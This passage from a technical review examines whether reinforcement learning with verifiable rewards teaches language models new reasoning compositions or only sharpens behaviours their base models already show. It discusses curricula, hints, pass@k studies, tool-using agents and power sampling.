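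The base model solved 3.6% of five-part chains, so the staged training did not start from a complete lack of rewards. If that rate applied to every chain, 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Training on five-part chains alone still failed to improve accuracy on them, so occasional successes were not enough in that run.

Motwani and colleagues also claim that staged training reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. In their simplified model, the clarity of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If each added part halves the success rate, direct training needs twice as many attempts per added part for an equally clear signal. Staged training moves to the next length only when the model has nearly mastered the current one. The attempts needed per update therefore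 grow in proportion to length.

The experiment did not meet that condition. To complete five-part chains half the time, a model must get each part right about 87% of the time once the earlier parts are right. The trained model completed only 9.8% of these chains. The results support training on short chains first, but the experiment did not test how the amount of training needed grows with chain length.

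This curriculum added answers to the shorter chains but no new written solutions. The answers gave the model feedback on the kind of intermediate result that a longer chain needs.

*Composition-RL* joins problems for the opposite purpose, to make easy ones harder. During ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems it solved on every attempt rose from near zero to about 75%. Like problems the model never solves, these give GRPO nothing to reinforce. Besides this model's gain on three-part problems, described earlier, training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on such problems from 58% to 78%. Both models started with accuracy far above zero, so the gains are not evidence that the composition had been absent.

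The model evidently benefited from having to solve the first problem and use its answer in the second. Training on two unconnected problems in one prompt gave worse results on standard benchmarks than ordinary training. Training on connected problems gave no gain over ordinary training when the model was given the first answer.

### Partial credit before a pass/fail reward

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a case much closer to zero. Their problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers, some of whom had also worked on OMEGA, turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

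Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. By the rule of three, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Training with GRPO and a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

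Training then switched back to the pass/fail reward, starting from a checkpoint of that run. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The final model also solved the held-out test problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

Each step sampled 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, that would give about one success every 13 steps, and GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success. The abrupt rise is weak evidence of a sudden discovery, because steady exponential growth can look just as abrupt. Going from 0.01% to 100% takes about 13 doublings, and the rate is still below 1% after the first six.

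The extra information here came from the individual test results, which the pass/fail reward combines into one. With 20 tests, a partial score has 21 possible values, so it can carry up to 4.4 bits per attempt instead of one. It also distinguishes better failures from worse ones, whereas a pass/fail reward is the same for every attempt until one passes all the tests.

Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right kind of puzzle. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing their size. Although the two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard, the first copy then mastered HAS almost completely, while the second stayed at a low success rate.

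Partial credit also has limits. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Passing some of the tests does not always bring a program closer to passing all of them.

### Starting from part of a solution

A trainer who has a worked solution can show the model the first part, reward the model for finishing the rest, and show less of the solution as the model improves. Bu and colleagues analyzed this curriculum of shrinking hints, and several groups have tried versions of it on language models.

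In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) adjust the share of the solution shown to the model separately for each problem. If the average reward reaches a threshold, the model sees less next time, and otherwise it sees more. They tested this on a task with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice and then a check bit, which is 1 if the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit contain an odd number of ones.

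A model that has learned the format but guesses the check bits gets all 16 right on average once in 65,536 attempts. If only the last pair is left to write, it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.2 1B learned the task in under 700 training steps when it was trained with partial solutions. When it was instead trained to imitate the 1,024 worked examples and then given ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the format.

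The gains were smaller on word problems. For pairs of GSM8K problems placed one after the other, reinforcement learning alone left a 3-billion-parameter model at 0%. Revealing partial solutions and gradually withdrawing them brought it to 49.2%, while imitating full solutions before reinforcement learning brought it to 42.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the solutions, and withdrawing them gradually added 6.5 percentage points. The method gave no benefit when ordinary reinforcement learning already earned nearly perfect rewards within a few steps.

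Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model succeeded at least once. Half of the training prompts contained the problem and its opening, and the other half contained only the problem. They never trained the model to imitate the openings.

These problems were less hopeless than 128 failures suggest. When the researchers measured the base model's success rate on them, it averaged 0.57%, and a problem with that success rate produces 128 failures in a row about 48% of the time. Ordinary RLVR on 256 such problems raised the average to 13.6% without any hints. The benefit of hints depended on what else was in the training set, as the success rates on the hard problems show:

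| Training set | Without hints: one attempt / 16 attempts | With hints: one attempt / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard problems | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| The same, plus 256 easier ones | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| The same, plus about 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

These tests included no hints, but the model had trained on the same problems, so it may have memorised some answers. Results on new problems are better evidence that it learned something general. In the largest mixture, adding hints raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 60.1% to 70.4% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

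Easier problems slowed progress here, although they had made learning possible on the star graphs. Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to interference, in which updates keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the rest. When they trained on one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one sped it up slightly. This fits the graph and Manufactoria results, in which easier problems helped only if they used a procedure that the hard ones also required.

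The model never learns to write the hint, so it is less obvious why practice with hints should help it solve problems without them. Qu and colleagues suggest that models often go back over the supplied steps as they work, and so practise from points they could also reach unaided. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to those steps. As they had predicted, it then did better with hints and worse without them.

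Other methods differ mainly in who writes the help and when the model sees it:

- *QuestA* (2025) adds partial solutions to hard training problems and none at test time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%, though some of this may be the effect of further reinforcement learning.
- *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserve hints for problems on which unaided attempts all fail. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes partial hints in the training of a large production model, on a schedule that gradually withdraws them.
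- In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model reads a failed attempt and the reference solution, and then writes a hint. It receives a penalty if the hint gives away the answer or a key calculation.
- *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes openings from successful attempts found by earlier sampling. Training reached the same reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, even counting the cost of that sampling.
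- In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the model writes easier versions of a problem for itself and then tries the original with their worked solutions in the prompt.

The last two methods can work without a human-written solution. If the openings come from the base model's own successes, the added information comes from drawing more samples and checking them, so the base model could already produce the composition given enough samples. But openings from a different family of models may contain steps that the base model would almost never take.

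### Training at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how hard RL training problems should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

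On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but never raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, did raise that share. It rose in this range and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model solved almost none. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not produce such gains.

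Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the model's "edge of competence" and argue that it reconciles the two sides of the dispute, because researchers who test familiar problems see only sharpening, while those who train just beyond them see new abilities. This explains much of the disagreement over results. But the edge is defined by what the base model can already solve occasionally, so a supporter of the sharpening view can call the first stage sharpening, and each later stage too.

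### Learnable from the base model, or latent in it

The experiments supplied quite different kinds of help:

| Experiment | Help during training | Source of the help |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Smaller graphs | Generated graphs with known answers |
| Motwani and colleagues | Shorter chains | Existing problems and answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of tests passed | The test cases behind the final reward |
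| Amani and colleagues | Openings of solutions, gradually withdrawn | Worked solutions to the training problems |
| Qu and colleagues | Short openings of solutions | Human-written solutions |

Success after staged training shows that the base model could learn the composition with that help, but not that the composition was already latent in it. If being learnable were enough, almost anything a model could be taught would count as latent, including an invented language it could learn from enough examples.

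Someone who thinks the compositions were latent can reply that every training run adds information. Even ordinary RLVR uses chosen problems and an answer key, and its rewards carry up to one bit per attempt. If any added information ruled out latency, then an ability that a model showed in 5% of attempts would no longer count as latent once RLVR made it reliable, which seems wrong.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the missing composition the help contained. The small graphs contained no part of a path through a large graph, so the model had to extend the procedure on its own. In the bit task, the worked solutions included the correct check bits for every training example, but the model still had to find a rule that worked on new inputs.

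It also matters whether other kinds of help would have worked as well. Random rewards improved some OLMo snapshots, which is good evidence that those models needed very little help. But on the star graphs and the HAS puzzles, similar amounts of practice on the wrong easier problems did not lead to success. This suggests that the right easier problems taught the base model part of a procedure it did not have in usable form.

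Zhang and colleagues measured the base model's contribution by varying only the pretraining and keeping the reinforcement learning the same. During pretraining, their models learned problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still couldn't solve harder problems in that setting after reinforcement learning on both. When it made up 1%, they could solve even 20-operation problems there.

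They conclude that "RL cannot synthesize capabilities from a void" and needs latent "seeds" to amplify. But the seeds were two-operation problems, and the models had not been trained on longer problems in that setting before reinforcement learning. The base model already had the primitives and had been trained on long chains in another setting. Whether the 20-operation solutions were also latent depends on whether a composition counts as latent when its parts are present.

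## Repeated sampling from general-purpose models on mathematics, code and tool use

Researchers rarely know which compositions a general-purpose model saw in pretraining, so they mostly compare its pass@k before and after RLVR. The base model should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows if training only makes existing solutions more common, but not if training makes new problems solvable.

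### Curves that cross

Most later studies respond to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained by RLVR. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three for programming and two for mathematics with images. The largest k was 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

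The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that test but lost the lead as the number of attempts grew.

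Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table shows the share of test problems solved as training went on:

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
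| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Even on the training problems, coverage fell from 67.2% to 64.3% while single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.9% to 42.5%. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes sampling more efficient but doesn't give the model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks.

The paper's data include exceptions to this pattern. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six matched the base model or beat it by up to 0.6 points. The loss of coverage is therefore clearer after long training than after short, and a small loss on one benchmark is weak evidence that training reduces coverage.

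By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every k. This training supplied solutions that the model did not have to find itself, so the result fits the view that ordinary RLVR is limited by what the model can sample.

### Whether the base model's successes are genuine

A base model might reach a right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On school-level word problems, each model solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without written reasoning. Among the hard problems they could judge, the base model had sound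 solutions to five of six, and the trained model to four of six.

They also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed and failed on four that the base model solved.

Finally, they measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The perplexity of these solutions matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were about as probable per token as the base model's more likely answers. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a solution can have low perplexity even if the base model almost never completes all of its steps. The sound solutions found by sampling are much better evidence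 that the base model could already solve these problems.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues used larger budgets and tracked individual questions. They made six comparisons between models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and their base models, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. The trained models kept 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve, and lost more than they gained in every comparison:

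| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Gained, as a share of the base model's failures | Lost, as a share of its successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

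Even two runs of the same model will differ by some gains and losses, because different rare successes turn up in each run, but there should be about as many gains as losses. The imbalance for the two ProRL models is far too large to be due to chance. For Phi-4, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 would arise by chance about a third of the time.

The base models had already solved most of the questions, so RLVR had more questions to lose than to gain. In four of the six comparisons, it gained a larger share of the questions the base model had failed than it lost of those the base model had solved (last two columns). Coverage still fell overall, but the raw counts understate how well RLVR reached new questions.

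Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024 attempts. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could perform the separate operations in these tasks but rarely combined them into a complete solution, and that RLVR made the combination more reliable. They present this as a hypothesis, along with the possibility that ProRL simply followed the answer format more consistently.

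They also measured how well each model predicted solutions written by two other systems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On competition questions that ProRL lost, its perplexity was higher than the base model's, for example 2.12 compared with 1.70 on Claude's solutions to AIME 2024. On questions that ProRL gained, its perplexity was lower, for example 1.38 compared with 1.65 on Claude's solutions in a collection of olympiad problems. This agrees with the sampling results, but version 1 of ProRL gained only three questions in that collection. Perplexity also rose on questions that neither model solved, so training may have made the model worse at predicting unfamiliar solutions in general.

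Part of the measured loss may come from the sampling settings. Both studies used a temperature of 0.6 and then sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. When a model has two options, these settings exclude an option whose original probability is below about 15%. Suppose training lowers an option from 20% to 10%. At temperature 1 the model could take it in a tenth of its attempts, but under these settings it never does, so no number of samples k will produce a solution that depends on it.

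Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model has lower coverage than the base model because its answers are less varied. They raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low variety does not explain the whole loss.

### Guessing and stricter measures

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly among them would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, a 64% chance in 1,024 and a more than 99.9% chance in 8,192. Real models don't guess uniformly, but they could still be right by luck, so a single success among thousands of attempts can be weak evidence of reasoning.

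Guessing also affects the comparison between models. After RLVR, a model gives fewer different answers than its base model does. Some of the questions that only the base model solves at large k may therefore be ones it got right by luck.

Lucky guesses can't account for all of the losses. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing curves on coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. On Minerva, where many answers are free-form, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL lost 22 questions and gained none.

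One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution's reasoning several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement.

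Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time, so the overall success rate is 26%. In a large group, attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.46 under GRPO, and the others about −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, as long as it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer also gets a positive advantage. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, while a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws.

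These results are compatible with the manual checks by Yue and colleagues. A base model can get most of its right answers to a hard question through faulty reasoning and still produce one sound solution among hundreds of attempts. The stricter measure would then show the trained model ahead over a larger number of attempts, but the base model could still catch up beyond 1,024. The result also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that makes mistakes and will tend to favour the trained model if it rates thorough explanations more highly. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, and they found the trained model ahead even when they required every verdict on a solution to be positive.

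Another remedy is to demand repeated success. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

At k = 1,024, about 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.3%. At large k, pass@k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds at all rather than how often it succeeds.

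One example is a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts per problem, but guessing uniformly among the 30 values would solve nearly 99% of them with 128 attempts each. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and GRPO training raised this to 22.7%. The share solved in at least four-fifths of attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

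A high threshold removes lucky guesses, but it also hides the difference between rare and absent abilities, which is central to the dispute. If training raises a problem's success rate from 5% to 50%, the problem newly counts as covered at a threshold of 20%, although the base model could already solve it in one attempt out of 20. Cover@τ is a good measure of how useful a model is, but both readings predict that it will rise. Checking the reasoning is a better test because it removes lucky answers while keeping rare but sound ones.

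### Longer training

Some researchers argue that most RLVR runs stop too early to produce new abilities. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues presented ProRL as evidence that prolonged training expands a model's reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers reported new reasoning patterns and suggested that earlier experiments had used too few kinds of task and too few training updates. They also acknowledged some loss of coverage as measured by pass@k. Wu and colleagues' results support both findings. The ProRL model made lasting gains on a few kinds of puzzle, but overall the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it had newly solved.

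Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the conflicting findings come from two stages of the same process. They analyse a model that chooses a single token v, with probability π(v). If A(v) is the average advantage of choosing it and η is the learning rate, one update changes the token's score by an average of

η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − the sum of π(u) × A(u) over all other tokens u].

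When the advantages average to zero, as they do in GRPO, this is simply η × π(v) × A(v). For example, suppose a model has three options at one step, and take the advantage to be an option's success rate minus the current average:

| Option | Success rate if chosen | Early probability | Early change in score, divided by η | Late probability | Late change in score, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
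| Familiar | 60% | 50% | +0.145 | 98% | +0.002 |
| Poor | 0% | 49% | −0.152 | 1% | −0.006 |
| Best | 100% | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.004 |

Early in training, the familiar option's score rises about 20 times as fast as the best option's. Yao and colleagues associate this "exploitation" stage with a loss of coverage. Once the familiar option dominates, it is barely better than the average, so its score almost stops rising. The best option's score now rises twice as fast, and a long enough training run can make that option common. Yao and colleagues associate this "exploration" stage with an expansion of what the model can do.

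The second stage starts only if the model still occasionally samples the best option. If that option's probability were one in a million instead of 1%, its score would rise about 10,000 times more slowly. The account explains how extended training can make a rare choice more likely, but gives no reason to expect a model to find a choice it never samples.

The evidence on timing is also mixed. Wu and colleagues followed a different 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of RLVR, with 256 attempts per question. Coverage of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose above its starting value partway through training, then fell below it. This is the opposite of the predicted order, and so is the steady loss over 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' run. Yao and colleagues could reply that both runs ended before the second stage, but unless they can say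 in advance when that stage should begin, no run that loses coverage can count against the theory.

### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many rounds of interaction might overcome the limits they had found. An agent can see the result of one action before choosing the next, so it gains information it did not have at the start. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it can search for the director and then for that person. An agent with only one search per attempt would have to know or guess one of the two facts, however many attempts it made.

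Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore measure PASS@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). This is the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows T rounds of interaction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searches of a small set of paragraphs, and tested it with up to 64 attempts and five rounds. On questions that needed two searches in sequence, the base model did slightly better on a single attempt, with a success rate of 36.3% compared with 33.5% for the trained model. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and within 64 attempts it solved 81 of 100 questions while the base model solved 77. On mathematics problems without a search tool, both models solved 84 of 100.

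Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is weak. The agent gained five questions and lost one, for a net gain of four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. They also say the base model could not solve the newly solved questions at any sampling budget, but 64 failures on each question can't show that. By the rule of three, the base model's success rate on each could still be more than 4%.

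The trained agent did not make better use of extra rounds either, as neither model improved noticeably after two rounds. Zhai and colleagues found that the trained agent was mainly better at reasoning about what it had retrieved, and they explain this as a reweighting of strategies that the base model already had. That explanation is compatible with the sharpening view.

Another copy of the model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the two-search questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two trained models could solve. The expert solutions seem to have narrowed the imitating model's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried 15 different sequences of searches on average, while the base model tried 40. Imitation can therefore widen or narrow coverage, depending on what the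 model imitates.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several interactive tasks, and the trained models stayed ahead of their base models at every k up to 128. The lead depended on how many turns the agent had. For the smaller model, the share of tasks solved within eight attempts was:

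| Task | A quarter of the turns: base / trained | All turns: base / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | 30.3% / 28.7% | 61.6% / 72.4% |
| Programming with test results | 34.0% / 29.2% | 48.3% / 59.0% |
| Calling software tools | 3.0% / 2.5% | 26.4% / 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% / 23.1% | 33.5% / 46.0% |

The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes but did not choose better actions in general. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and base models in the same situations, the trained model chose the better action in only 43% of cases on the grid and 47% in programming. After a deliberately introduced mistake, it did so in about two-thirds of cases. It then solved 51.3% of these grid tasks, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%.

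Better recovery from errors would explain why the agents needed more turns to show their advantage, and it fits the arithmetic of recovery in long chains. Practice on correct single steps would not teach recovery, because it includes no errors to recover from.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to recorded attempts at command-line tasks. On average, the base model gave the trained model's individual actions a probability only about seven times lower than it gave its own. But over a complete successful attempt by the trained model, the trained model gave the text a probability roughly 10^99 times higher than the base model did (a difference of about 228 in natural log). They take this as a possible explanation for why the base model cannot match the trained model by resampling.

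The second number does not support that conclusion by itself, because it compares the probabilities of texts rather than behaviours. The pass@k curves are better evidence. They show that training extended what the agents could do within 128 attempts, though sharpening could also produce a lead within that range, as with the nested string functions.

### Small models and short tasks

None of these studies compares a frontier model with its own base model. The largest model in any of them has 32 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues say the field relies on small and medium-sized models because RLVR is expensive. Larger models may have more reliable primitives and may produce a successful composition more often before training. That would give RLVR more to reinforce, and it could also make more of the eventual ability look latent. The existing comparisons don't show which effect is more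 important.

Some of the base models had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger system. ProRL, for example, started from a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, so its pass@k curves show what further reinforcement learning added to that model, not what reinforcement learning had contributed to DeepSeek-R1's abilities.

The benchmarks also leave little room for new compositions. ProRL's base model solved 91% of the mathematics questions at least once, leaving only 136 of 1,547 for training to add. Benchmarks like these mix shallow and deep problems without recording how many dependent steps each one takes. If a trained model lost three of 90 shallow problems but solved four of ten deep ones instead of two, total coverage would fall by one problem even though coverage of deep problems doubled. In the string experiment, where the depth was known, the same trained model lost its lead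 on shallow problems and extended it on deep ones.

Most of the trained models also learned from problems that their base models could already solve some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on problems the base model never solves. A loss of coverage under standard RLVR is therefore only weak evidence about staged training.

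Even the agent tasks are short compared with the work that frontier systems now do. The longest task in Zhu and colleagues' main tests allowed 70 moves on a grid, while the strongest agents complete software tasks that take people many hours. Testing this on such long tasks would require access to a frontier model from before and after its reinforcement learning, and enough attempts by the earlier version to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

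## How little prompting or training brings out an unsampled behaviour

Researchers can look for a behaviour that a base model rarely shows by drawing thousands of samples, but this takes a lot of compute. They can also make a small change to the prompt or weights and see whether the behaviour appears. If a short prompt or a tiny weight update makes a previously unseen behaviour reliable, the model probably already had most of what the behaviour requires, because the change is too small to have supplied it. The change must also be general, not a hint that gives away the answer to one problem.

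Researchers call bringing out an unsampled behaviour "elicitation", a term that implies the model already had the ability. They measure the size of the intervention in different units, including extra computation during decoding, words of prompt, training examples and trained parameters.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The lightest intervention changes only how answers are sampled, not the weights or the prompt. Karan and Du (2025) reasoned in *Reasoning with Sampling* that if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to sharpen that distribution directly. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each whole answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability of y. With α = 4, their usual setting, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

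Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which can give a different result from power sampling. Suppose only one text starts with opening A, with a probability of 40%, and three texts start with opening B, with a probability of 20% each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 sharpens the openings' totals, 40% and 60%, and picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 sharpens the probabilities of the complete texts and picks A about 84% of the time.

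Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]),

where q(b | a) is the chance of turning text a into text b by such a rewrite. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but no training, worked solutions or answer checker. The table compares single-attempt accuracy with that of models trained by GRPO on mathematics:

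| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming (HumanEval) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

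On mathematics, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain, and a low temperature alone achieved half to two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that most of the gain on this benchmark was sharpening. The programming results are less informative, because the GRPO training did not include programming and made Phi worse at it.

The base models already solved half of the mathematics problems on the first attempt, so these solutions were never rare. With many attempts, power sampling and ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the same share of problems. Power sampling made existing successes more reliable but did not solve new problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

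### When the better step is not the most probable one

Power sampling assumes that continuations to which the base model assigns higher probability tend to be correct more often, as a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states. Where this is false, sharpening makes correct answers less likely. In the earlier example of 50 independent steps, power sampling has the same effect as a lower temperature, so it helps if the right token ranks first at every step and hurts if a wrong token outranks it.

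Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems, from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. With a larger base model, power sampling did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on both years' problems.

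Poor ranking may not be the only cause. Power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and ten rewrites per block may be too few for answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

To find out which choices mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. Where their most probable next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. Everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from GRPO. All these answers began with "Alright". When they kept that opening but used the base model's top token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. A substantial part of the gain therefore came from later tokens that the base model did not rank first, which greedy decoding would never choose. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues,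 2026) reports that power sampling also changes the base distribution mainly at a few uncertain points, but the choice of token there depends only on the base model's probabilities.

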